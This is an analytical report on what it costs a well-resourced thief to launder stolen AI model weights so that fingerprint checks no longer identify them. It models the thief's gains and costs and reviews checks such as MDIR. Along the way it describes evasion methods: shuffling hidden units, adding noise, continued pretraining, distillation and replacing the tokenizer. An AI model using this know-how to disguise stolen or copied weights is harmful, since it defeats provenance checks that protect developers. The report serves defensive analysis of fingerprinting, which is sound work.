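# What it costs a well-resourced thief to launder stolen AI weights past fingerprint checks

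## Stolen weights, fingerprint checks and the sum to be done

A fingerprint check tests whether one AI model derives from another. If someone copies a model that a company spent heavily to train and releases it under a new name, a match is evidence of where it came from. A thief who expects such a test can launder the stolen model beforehand by changing it until the test no longer finds a match. Laundering takes computing time and calendar time, and it often makes the model less capable. Whether fingerprints deter theft depends largely on how these drawbacks compare with what the thief stood to gain.

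### What the thief takes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Developers start with random weights, feed the network examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. The finished weights and the code that runs them are enough to use the model.

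Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous quantity of general text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but much more human labour. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the results of both stages.

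Model weights are worth stealing, according to a RAND (2024) study of how to protect them, because they embody the data, computing and algorithmic improvements that went into training. Anyone reproducing them legitimately would need all three. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the computing to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure of the network before training begins. RAND estimated the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of text a model processes, roughly four for every three words), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

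The weights are also a single file that a thief can copy, even if it runs to terabytes. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. It adds that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a thief who takes the weights may also get a little of the know-how.

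### Marks and checks

A fingerprint, in the broad sense, is any feature of a model that lets an examiner recognise it or a model derived from it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses the word only for methods that leave the model unmodified, and calls anything the owner adds a watermark. *CTCC* (2025) uses "fingerprinting" for both. The broad sense suits a question about cost because the thief has to deal with both kinds.

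An inserted mark is a fingerprint the owner adds on purpose. Mapmakers have similarly drawn streets that do not exist and then looked for them on rivals' maps. In *EditMF*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) insert invented facts into a language model, linking a fictitious author to a novel and its protagonist. The owner later asks a suspect model for the protagonist's name, and an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

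An intrinsic fingerprint needs no such preparation because ordinary training produces it. Two developers who train networks of identical design from different random starting values end up with different weights, and models built from either set keep much of that difference.

Checks also differ in what the examiner can access. In a white-box check, the examiner has the suspect model's weights and can compare them directly with the original's. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models this way, using only their weights. In a black-box check, the examiner can only send prompts and read the replies, which is usually the case when the suspect model runs as a cloud service.

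The two distinctions can combine in different ways. The invented novel is an inserted mark with a black-box check, and Thakur and Khoury's comparison is a white-box check of an intrinsic fingerprint. According to *CTCC*, intrinsic methods typically need white-box access, though *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* is one exception.

A thief who publishes the weights lets anyone run either kind of check, while one who sells access and keeps the weights private faces only the black-box kind, unless a court or regulator can compel more. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), a paper on inserted marks, assumes an adversary of the second kind, and its assumptions seem fair for a competent thief. The adversary has the full weights, knows that they may contain a mark but not what it looks like, and can both modify the model and block suspicious queries.

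### Three ways to launder

Continued pretraining means training the stolen model further on large amounts of general text or code, to try to move its weights far enough from the original that the fingerprint no longer matches. Distillation means training a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the stolen model, the teacher. Architecture conversion means changing the model's structure while reusing many of its weights, which can defeat a check that only compares models of the same shape.

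The routes differ in whether the new model inherits the stolen weights. Thakur and Khoury count two models as related if both inherit weights from a common ancestor, and call a model made by modifying another's weights a weight descendant. Continued pretraining and architecture conversion both produce weight descendants. A student trained from random weights is not a weight descendant, even if it imitates its teacher perfectly. A white-box check for inherited weights should therefore correctly find none, although the student's abilities came from the stolen model. An examiner who wants to catch that student has to look for traces of the teacher in its behaviour.

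### The thief

The thief is a state-backed laboratory or a large technology firm, with its own engineers and data centre. It can already train large models and wants to get further ahead than its own work would take it. A criminal group that sells a copied file and an employee who leaks one out of spite are different cases, because they couldn't afford much laundering and have little research that would benefit from a lead.

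There is public evidence that firms of this size want what a theft would give them. The NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) accuses six firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models by querying them, and reports that such firms get significantly shorter development timelines and lower training costs. These firms did not steal weights; they saw only outputs, through accounts that the American companies could close. A thief with the weights can run the model in its own data centre for as long as it likes, and the owner cannot cut off access.

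There is much less evidence of weight theft on this scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND also warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a short public list is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

### The account

The thief's position comes down to one line. Its net gain is the value of the lead, minus what laundering costs in compute, delay and lost capability, minus the remaining chance of being identified times the penalty. In symbols:

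G = V − (K + D + Q) − p × F

- V is the value of the lead time, meaning the months by which the theft puts the thief ahead of where it would otherwise be.
- K is the bill for the computing that laundering uses.
- D is the value of the time that passes while the thief launders the model and cannot yet release it.
- Q is the value lost because the laundered model is weaker than the stolen one.
- p is the chance that somebody still identifies the model after laundering, by a fingerprint or by any other means.
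- F is the penalty if they do: lawsuits, sanctions, lost customers, a diplomatic row.

The quantities are all in dollars except p, which is a probability. V and F are the hardest to estimate, and for a state the dollar figures are at best a rough proxy for something other than money.

K and D are separate costs even though the same training run causes both. K is what the thief pays to rent chips or, if it owns them, the value of the other work they would have done. D is what the thief loses because its rivals keep advancing during the delay. Doubling the number of chips roughly halves the delay but doesn't change the computing bill, so a thief with a large data centre can reduce D but not K.

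The equation also gives a condition for bothering to launder at all. Write p₀ for the chance of identification if the thief releases the model unchanged. That option is worth V − p₀ × F. Laundering beats it only when

K + D + Q < (p₀ − p) × F

The left side is the cost of laundering and the right side is the penalty it avoids. The value of the thief's lead has dropped out, so a thief with a very valuable lead has no more reason to launder than one with a modest lead. It may even have less, because it is likely to lose more from each day of delay. If the penalty F is close to zero, say because the thief's home courts will not act on a match and its customers do not care, laundering is a waste of money and even a perfect fingerprint check changes nothing.

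A thief can also avoid fingerprint checks by using the stolen model only internally. Developers can deploy models for their own staff and research, and outsiders generally know little about this use. An examiner then has neither weights to inspect nor a service to query. The thief does no laundering, so K, D and Q are all zero, and a fingerprint check adds nothing to p. However, the thief loses the part of V that depends on selling or publishing the model. That could be most of the value for a firm that wants revenue, but very little for a state laboratory that wants a better research tool.

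### Turning training into days and dollars

Two rules of thumb cover most of the computing. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines that help developers work out whether EU rules apply to them, gives the standard approximation for training a large language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Running the network forward on one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six. Running a finished model involves only the forward part:

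running operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, advises counting only the active parts of these models, so "parameters" in both rules means active parameters. The rules are approximate. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, and the sums below can reasonably be trusted to the same degree.

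The reference case uses an invented model and data centre, with illustrative numbers. The model has 500 billion active parameters, and its owner pretrained it on 50 trillion tokens. The first rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly three times as many.

The thief has 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do this work, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second. At that speed, the job takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per accelerator-hour, running the whole cluster costs 2.4 million dollars a day.

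| Reference case (illustrative) | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion |
| Pretraining data | 50 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining compute | 1.5 × 10^26 operations |
| Thief's cluster | 50,000 accelerators |
| Useful speed of each accelerator | 4 × 10^14 operations per second |
| Work the cluster does in a day | 1.7 × 10^24 operations |
| Tokens of further training in a day | about 0.58 trillion |
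| Cost of a day at $2 per accelerator-hour | $2.4 million |
| Time to repeat the pretraining | about 87 days |
| Cost of repeating the pretraining | about $208 million |

The assumed speed may be too high, because chips never reach their advertised peak in practice. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI takes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of it. The reference figure would be about 40% of that peak, which is optimistic for the H800, though a newer chip with a higher peak could reach it more easily. With H800s and Epoch AI's range, the 87 days would become 100 to 234, and the bill would grow in proportion. Generating text, which distillation requires, is less efficient still, so a day spent running the model produces fewer tokens than one would calculate from the second rule alone.

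The 87 days and $208 million are roughly what the thief would spend on computing to redo the pretraining itself, if it already had the data and the methods. Starting over would cost more, because these figures leave out post-training, failed experiments, salaries and the collection of 50 trillion tokens. A laundering route that takes a few days on the cluster uses up little of the saving in computing that made the theft attractive, while one that takes 60 or 70 days uses up much of it.

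Some invented numbers show how the condition for laundering works with this cluster. Suppose the penalty is worth $100 million to the thief, and laundering would cut the chance of identification from 90% to 20%. The thief should be willing to spend up to $70 million on laundering in total. If delay and lost capability cost nothing, $70 million would pay for 29 days on the cluster, enough to train the model on about 17 trillion more tokens. If each day of delay also cost the thief $5 million, it would cover only nine and a half days.

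## What the theft was worth before any laundering

The condition for laundering does not depend on V, the value of the lead, but V determines whether the theft is profitable and how much each day of delay costs. An analyst can estimate V in months, then convert the months to dollars. The number of months depends on how far behind the leading laboratories the thief would have been without the theft.

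### How far followers trail

Most published measurements compare closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the gap between China and the United States.

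Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when the researchers required the open model's score to be higher outright.

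The same data support a longer estimate. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower improving at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to close the gap.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also arrived at eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method comes from educational testing. Each model is treated like a student with an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is

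p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five subject areas, and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, although their developers released the two models a day apart.

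DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of test questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's own private software test, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that the developers of open-weight models tune them more to public tests. The private results matter more to a thief who wants a model for real work.

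Estimates of how far a single model lags can nearly double depending on the measure. On the public index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead matched it with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, though in cyber skills it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old.

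The largest discrepancy concerns Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). When British and American government testers then examined its hacking skills, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

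Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

These lags all compare released models, but a thief inside a laboratory's network might take an unreleased one. According to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Anthropic gave its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners in April 2026. CAISI later tested it against public models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview was barely ahead of GPT-5.5, at 80% to 78%. An unreleased model's lead over public ones can evidently vary widely by skill.

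Outsiders can't measure how many months the unreleased part of the lead adds, so an analyst has to assume a figure. The reference case uses leads of four, eight and twelve months, which cover most of the range. Four is Epoch AI's generous estimate for 2026, eight is CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, and twelve adds an assumed four months to CAISI's eight for a model that its owner has not yet released. The actual gain depends on how far behind the particular thief is. A laboratory that is two months behind gains only two months by stealing a released model, and less if the model was already some weeks old when the laboratory copied it.

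### What the thief saves in spending

Theft can also save money. The saving is whatever the thief would otherwise have spent, which may be much less than the victim spent.

The final training run, which produced the released model, is the easiest part to estimate. The table shows what the computing used to train several models would cost on the thief's cluster, based on Epoch AI's estimates of that computing and the reference case's price of 2 dollars per accelerator-hour. The developers may have paid quite different amounts.

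| Model | Release | Training operations | Cost at reference prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $694 million |
| Reference model | invented | 1.5 × 10^26 | $208 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | $13 million |
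| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5 million |

Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and it lists none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5. Still, the table suggests that followers need much less computing. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took roughly a seventh of the computing to train. If a thief would otherwise have trained an equally good model eight months later with the same reduction in computing, the theft saves it about $30 million on the reference model's final run, not $208 million.

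The cost of the final training run leaves out experiments, data and staff, which makes DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading. The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the figure because it omits the value of data that they believe DeepSeek extracted from American models. Even if they are wrong about the data, the figure can't have covered much besides DeepSeek V3's final run, which alone comes to nearly $5 million at reference prices.

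Developers seldom publish their other costs, so the reference case also assumes that experiments and failed runs use twice the computing of the final run, and that data and staff together cost as much as the final run. The whole programme then costs four times $208 million, or $832 million. If both ratios were halved, it would cost $520 million. These ratios are guesses, and an analyst with a budget for a particular laboratory should replace them.

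However, the thief described here would not save most of that money. It wants to keep building models, so it goes on paying its researchers and running experiments after the theft. It might cancel one final training run and buy less data. Only a thief that shuts down its own programme saves the full amount, and it would then have nothing to fall back on when the stolen model ages. Of that money, V should include only the spending the thief actually cancels.

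### What the weights leave out

Someone who copies only the weights may struggle to run them at first. The file lists the arrays of numbers and their sizes, often with informative names, but some details of how the network combines them may exist only in the code. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor guessed that reconstructing a model from a bare list of arrays might take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished inventions it contained. The contributor added that getting Google's open-weight Gemma to work properly took real effort even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. These are informal guesses, and the top of the range would apply only to a very unusual design. Others in the discussion thought that anyone able to steal the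 weights could probably steal some of the code too. A well-staffed thief would probably be delayed by weeks, unless the design is strange.

The missing training code and data matter more later. A thief can fine-tune the stolen model without them, but it can't easily repeat the original training or build the next version, because most of the know-how stays with the owner. The theft therefore gives the thief a one-time advance but does little to speed up its own research, although studying or using a better model may help somewhat.

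The thief also needs hardware to serve the model to users. At two operations per parameter, an accelerator in the reference cluster could generate at most 400 tokens a second from the stolen model, and considerably fewer in practice. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for laundering or research. Buying more chips may be hard, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens as growing much faster than capacity to generate them. A thief that can't serve many users gets less revenue from the same lead.

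### How the lead runs down

A stolen model stays as it was when it was copied, while everyone else's models improve. GPT-5, for example, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. An open-weight model from Alibaba had reached 145.8 two weeks earlier. Among later open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 146.5 in December and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in late January. In April, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. A little over eight months after GPT-5's release, someone who had stolen its weights on the first day would have had a model that scored lower than one anybody could download. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the date when open-weight models overtook GPT-5 is approximate.

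In that example the lead shrank in jumps and changed little before January. For planning, it is easier to assume a steady decline. If the thief's own programme would have reached the stolen model's level after L months, then L − m months of lead remain after m months.

The value shrinks faster than the lead, because the early months are worth the most. Suppose the thief's benefit at any moment is proportional to the lead it still has. Adding up the benefit over the whole period gives an amount proportional to L²/2. If the thief has to wait m months before it can use the model, what remains is proportional to (L − m)²/2, so

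share of V remaining = ((L − m) / L)²

Each cell in the table shows the months of lead left, followed by the share of V a thief would still get by first releasing the model at that point.

| Months after the theft | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| 1 | 3 (56%) | 7 (77%) | 11 (84%) |
| 2 | 2 (25%) | 6 (56%) | 10 (69%) |
| 3 | 1 (6%) | 5 (39%) | 9 (56%) |
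| 4 | 0 | 4 (25%) | 8 (44%) |
| 5 | 0 | 3 (14%) | 7 (34%) |
| 6 | 0 | 2 (6%) | 6 (25%) |
| 7 | 0 | 1 (2%) | 5 (17%) |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 (11%) |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A month of laundering costs the thief 44% of the value of a four-month lead but only 16% of the value of a twelve-month lead. The twelve-month lead still loses more dollars because it was worth more to begin with. If the first day of delay costs $5 million in each case, then under this rule a four-month lead is worth about $305 million, an eight-month lead about $610 million, and a twelve-month lead about $915 million.

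The squared rule is only one possibility. If every day ahead is worth the same to the thief, however large the lead, the value of the theft falls in proportion to the delay. A month's delay to an eight-month lead then removes 12.5% of the value, compared with 23% under the squared rule. A thief that needs to be ahead on a particular date, for a military purpose or a product launch, may lose nothing if laundering finishes by then and everything if it finishes later. The value also falls more slowly if the thief's own engineers can keep improving the stolen model, and more slowly still if the thief uses the model internally while laundering a copy for release.

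### Querying instead of stealing

Using these leads to value the theft assumes that a thief without the weights would be where followers are now, but followers have other ways to catch up. One is to distil a closed model by querying it through its public interface. The follower doesn't need to break in, and its model contains none of the closed model's weights for a fingerprint check to find.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms of this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies date the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and think the Chinese government probably knew about them. They say the firms targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok for skills such as step-by-step reasoning, software engineering and acting as agents. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's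 Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The firms allegedly got round regional blocks by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

In their summary, the agencies don't estimate how much time and money querying supposedly saved, but the amounts of data suggest some limits to the savings. Fifty billion tokens would be a thousandth of what the reference model's owner used for pretraining. That much data can teach a model to reason through problems or use tools, but the developer still has to do most of the pretraining itself.

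Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and early 2025. But the list includes Grok 4 from July 2025, GPT-5 from August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late September. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. These errors weaken the advisory as evidence of which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own, though they don't show that the querying never happened.

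China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also said that she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The commerce ministry gave a more substantial answer, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations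 and smears*, knew of none of the companies publicly rebutting the particulars by 10 September.

The general charge has some support from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which would fit the allegation about Kimi K3. Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim, but they can also see their own traffic. Substantial querying seems likely, but how many months it saved is much less certain.

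A theft is worth less to a firm that could partly catch up by querying the model. Suppose a firm would be twelve months behind on its own work but eight months behind with the help of querying. Stealing the weights then gains it eight months instead of twelve. Under the squared rule, in which value rises with the square of the months gained, the theft is worth only 44% as much as it would be if querying were impossible. The theft also saves less money, because querying already gives the firm a cheaper route to a good model.

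The measured lags already include any help from querying, so subtracting it again would count it twice. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. If the agencies are right, it was that far behind even after more than a year of querying. If they are wrong and querying contributed little, the lag reflects DeepSeek's own work. In either case, stolen weights would have added about eight months. They would add more for a thief that can't query or doesn't dare to.

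The value of stolen weights could also grow if American companies get better at stopping distillation. The agencies advise them to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less valuable. For now, querying is a cheap alternative that a firm can repeat with every new release, while a theft gives it only one model. But querying works only on models that outsiders can use, so a thief who wants a laboratory's unreleased model has no substitute for the weights.

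## Cheap changes to the weights and what the checks still see

Retraining a stolen model takes days or weeks. A thief could first try changes that take minutes, such as reordering the numbers in the file, rounding them, deleting some or adding random noise. These changes defeat a check that compares two files number by number. Better white-box checks hold up well, although most tests against deliberate disguise have used small models.

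### Different weights, same function

Each hidden unit in a layer adds up the layer's inputs using one set of weights and passes the result on using another. If someone swaps two units in the file, along with the weights going in and out of them, the numbers move but the network computes exactly what it did before. The same is true of any reordering. For a layer of 10,000 units, the number of possible orderings has more than 35,000 digits.

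Besides reordering, in some designs a thief can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the output. An examiner therefore can't conclude much from two files looking different.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury took fine-tuned versions of four public models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and shuffled their hidden units. The cosine similarity with the original lost more than 93% of its signal in every case.

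Shuffling costs almost nothing. The reference model's 500 billion active parameters take up a terabyte at two bytes each, which a machine reading a gigabyte a second can read in about 17 minutes. Even if shuffling cost $1,000, it would be worthwhile for a thief facing a $100 million penalty if it lowered the chance of identification by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. Examiners should assume that a careful thief has already made every change of this kind.

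A check can cope with reordering by undoing it before comparing the models. The first tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) skip this step. They compare model A with model B and with many randomly shuffled copies of B. If A fits the real B much better than it fits the copies, the two are probably related. The tests give exact p-values, meaning the probability of so good a fit if the models were unrelated, but they stop working if somebody reordered either model after training.

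The robust test does not rely on that assumption. In the layers that most current language models use, two separate sets of weights feed each hidden unit. The test matches the units of the two models once with each set. The two matchings agree closely if one model derives from the other, whatever order the units are in, and only by chance if the models are unrelated. The results for 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance, while every related pair had a score of almost zero, which indicates a relationship.

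Zhu and colleagues also simulated a fairly determined adversary. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, they replaced the main processing part of one layer at a time with a new one trained from scratch. The test still linked the model to Llama 2, whichever of the 32 layers they changed. Replacing all 32 at once would be a harder test but much more expensive.

Instead of undoing the reordering, a check can compute something that reordering can't affect. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) lists several such checks, including GhostSpec, which uses the singular values of the weights (numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in each direction). Of the two checks below, MDIR finds the reordering, while centered residual signatures use quantities that reordering can't affect.

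### MDIR: lining up two models' embeddings

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) starts with the embeddings. A language model first turns each token into a list of n numbers, one per channel. The embedding matrix E stores these lists, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each channel. Models with around 7 billion parameters often have 4,096 channels.

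The channels act as a coordinate system, and the random starting weights determine its orientation. Training adjusts weights only in directions that improve the model's predictions. Rotating the whole coordinate system doesn't change the predictions, so training doesn't rotate it. Two models with different random starts should therefore keep unrelated orientations even if they are trained on the same data, while a copy keeps the orientation of its source. This argument is exact for some training algorithms but not for the widely used AdamW, so the case for MDIR rests partly on experiments.

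The examiner first takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and looks for the rotation (or reflection) that brings the suspect's embeddings E′ as close as possible to the original's. This has a direct solution:

Ũ = Ortho(E′ᵀE), where Ortho(A) = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2)

For an untouched copy, Ũ has 1s along its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Reordering the channels moves the 1s but still leaves a single 1 in each row and column. Further training blurs the pattern.

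Next, the examiner uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that avoids trying every possibility, to find the one-to-one matching of channels that agrees best with Ũ. Each matching picks n entries of Ũ, one from each row and column, and the score c is their sum, which equals n for a perfect match.

The last step is to work out how surprising c is. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the models are unrelated, takes Ũ to be equally likely to be any rotation. For a matching chosen in advance, the score then behaves much like a standard normal variable, with an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1, however large n is. The chance of reaching c falls roughly as e^(−c²/2). But the examiner picked the best of n! matchings (n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n), so the chance has to be multiplied by n!. Taking logarithms gives

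ln p = ln(n!) − c²/2

This is an upper limit on p, apart from a small correction that Zhang and Goldstein ignore.

Suppose n is 4,096 and c is 0.4n, or about 1,638, which is typical of the related models they describe. Then ln(n!) is about 29,979 and c²/2 is about 1,342,177. Subtracting the second from the first gives ln p ≈ −1,312,198, and dividing by 2.303 to convert to powers of ten gives p ≈ 10^−570,000.

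By the same formula, with 4,096 channels, the limit on p drops below 1 only once c exceeds about 245, or 6% of its maximum. It then falls so fast that p is already about 10^−6,500 at c = 300. A thief would have to destroy nearly all of the alignment to escape this test, because destroying half of it would still leave an extremely small p-value.

A p-value of 10^−570,000 is the probability of a match at least this strong if the null hypothesis holds exactly, not the probability that the suspect's developer is innocent. Zhang and Goldstein prove that the null hypothesis holds when the suspect's embeddings are independent random numbers from a bell curve, as they are at the start of training. A trained model's embeddings aren't random, because they reflect how people use words. The chance of a false match in practice depends on how much this affects the test, and on ordinary mistakes such as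 testing the wrong file.

One experiment suggests that shared training data has little effect on the fingerprint check MDIR. The researchers trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two sets of training data. MDIR linked only the models with the same starting weights. Training on the same data produced some similar patterns inside the layers but no significant match. MDIR also found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models that different companies developed independently.

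### How MDIR performed

Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao, Li and colleagues introduced in *SoK* (2025). It contains 149 models and variants built from seven base models with 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, quantization and merging with other models. The table compares MDIR with four earlier white-box checks. The last column gives the share of derived models that each check caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated models.

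| Check | Accuracy | Derived models caught |
|---|---|---|
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |

MDIR's results didn't depend on a carefully chosen cut-off. Any p-value threshold between 0.001 and about 10^−125,000 would have given the same verdicts.

LeaFBench covers changes that honest developers make, though, and some of them pose no challenge to a white-box check. For instance, adding a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) leaves the weights unchanged. The benchmark is good evidence that MDIR can recognise ordinary derivatives, but weaker evidence that it can recognise one a thief is trying to hide.

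Two further experiments tested more hostile changes. The first added random noise to the embeddings of two models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. At a noise level of 1, the noise was as large as the embeddings. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Noise level | MDIR score, share of maximum | Cosine similarity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
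| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.995 | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.707 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 0.316 | 24.9% |

At a noise level of 1, the model scored no better than chance, while MDIR still reported an almost perfect match. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B degraded sooner, falling from 50% to 40% on MMLU at a noise level of 0.3. MDIR probably holds up because it combines evidence from every token in the vocabulary, so random errors largely cancel out. The model lacks this protection because it has to use each noisy embedding individually. Adding noise therefore takes almost no compute but destroys the model's value before it lowers p. Because the noise was random, this experiment doesn't show how MDIR would perform against changes designed to defeat it.

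In the second experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This meant they also had to replace the embedding matrix, and they filled the new one with zeros. They left all the other weights at their original values, then trained the model on 12.05 billion tokens.

| Further training (billion tokens) | Channels matched correctly, of 896 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
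| 1.64 | 110 | not significant |
| 3.28 | 828 | 10^−4,750 |
| 4.82 | 896 | 10^−11,813 |
| 12.05 | 896 | 10^−20,806 |

After 1.64 billion tokens of training, the new embeddings showed no significant match, but they were still poorly trained, and an examiner could have compared the other layers. Further training brought the match back and made the model easier to identify. The rest of the network was still adapted to inputs in the old coordinate system, so the new embeddings had to fit that system to be useful.

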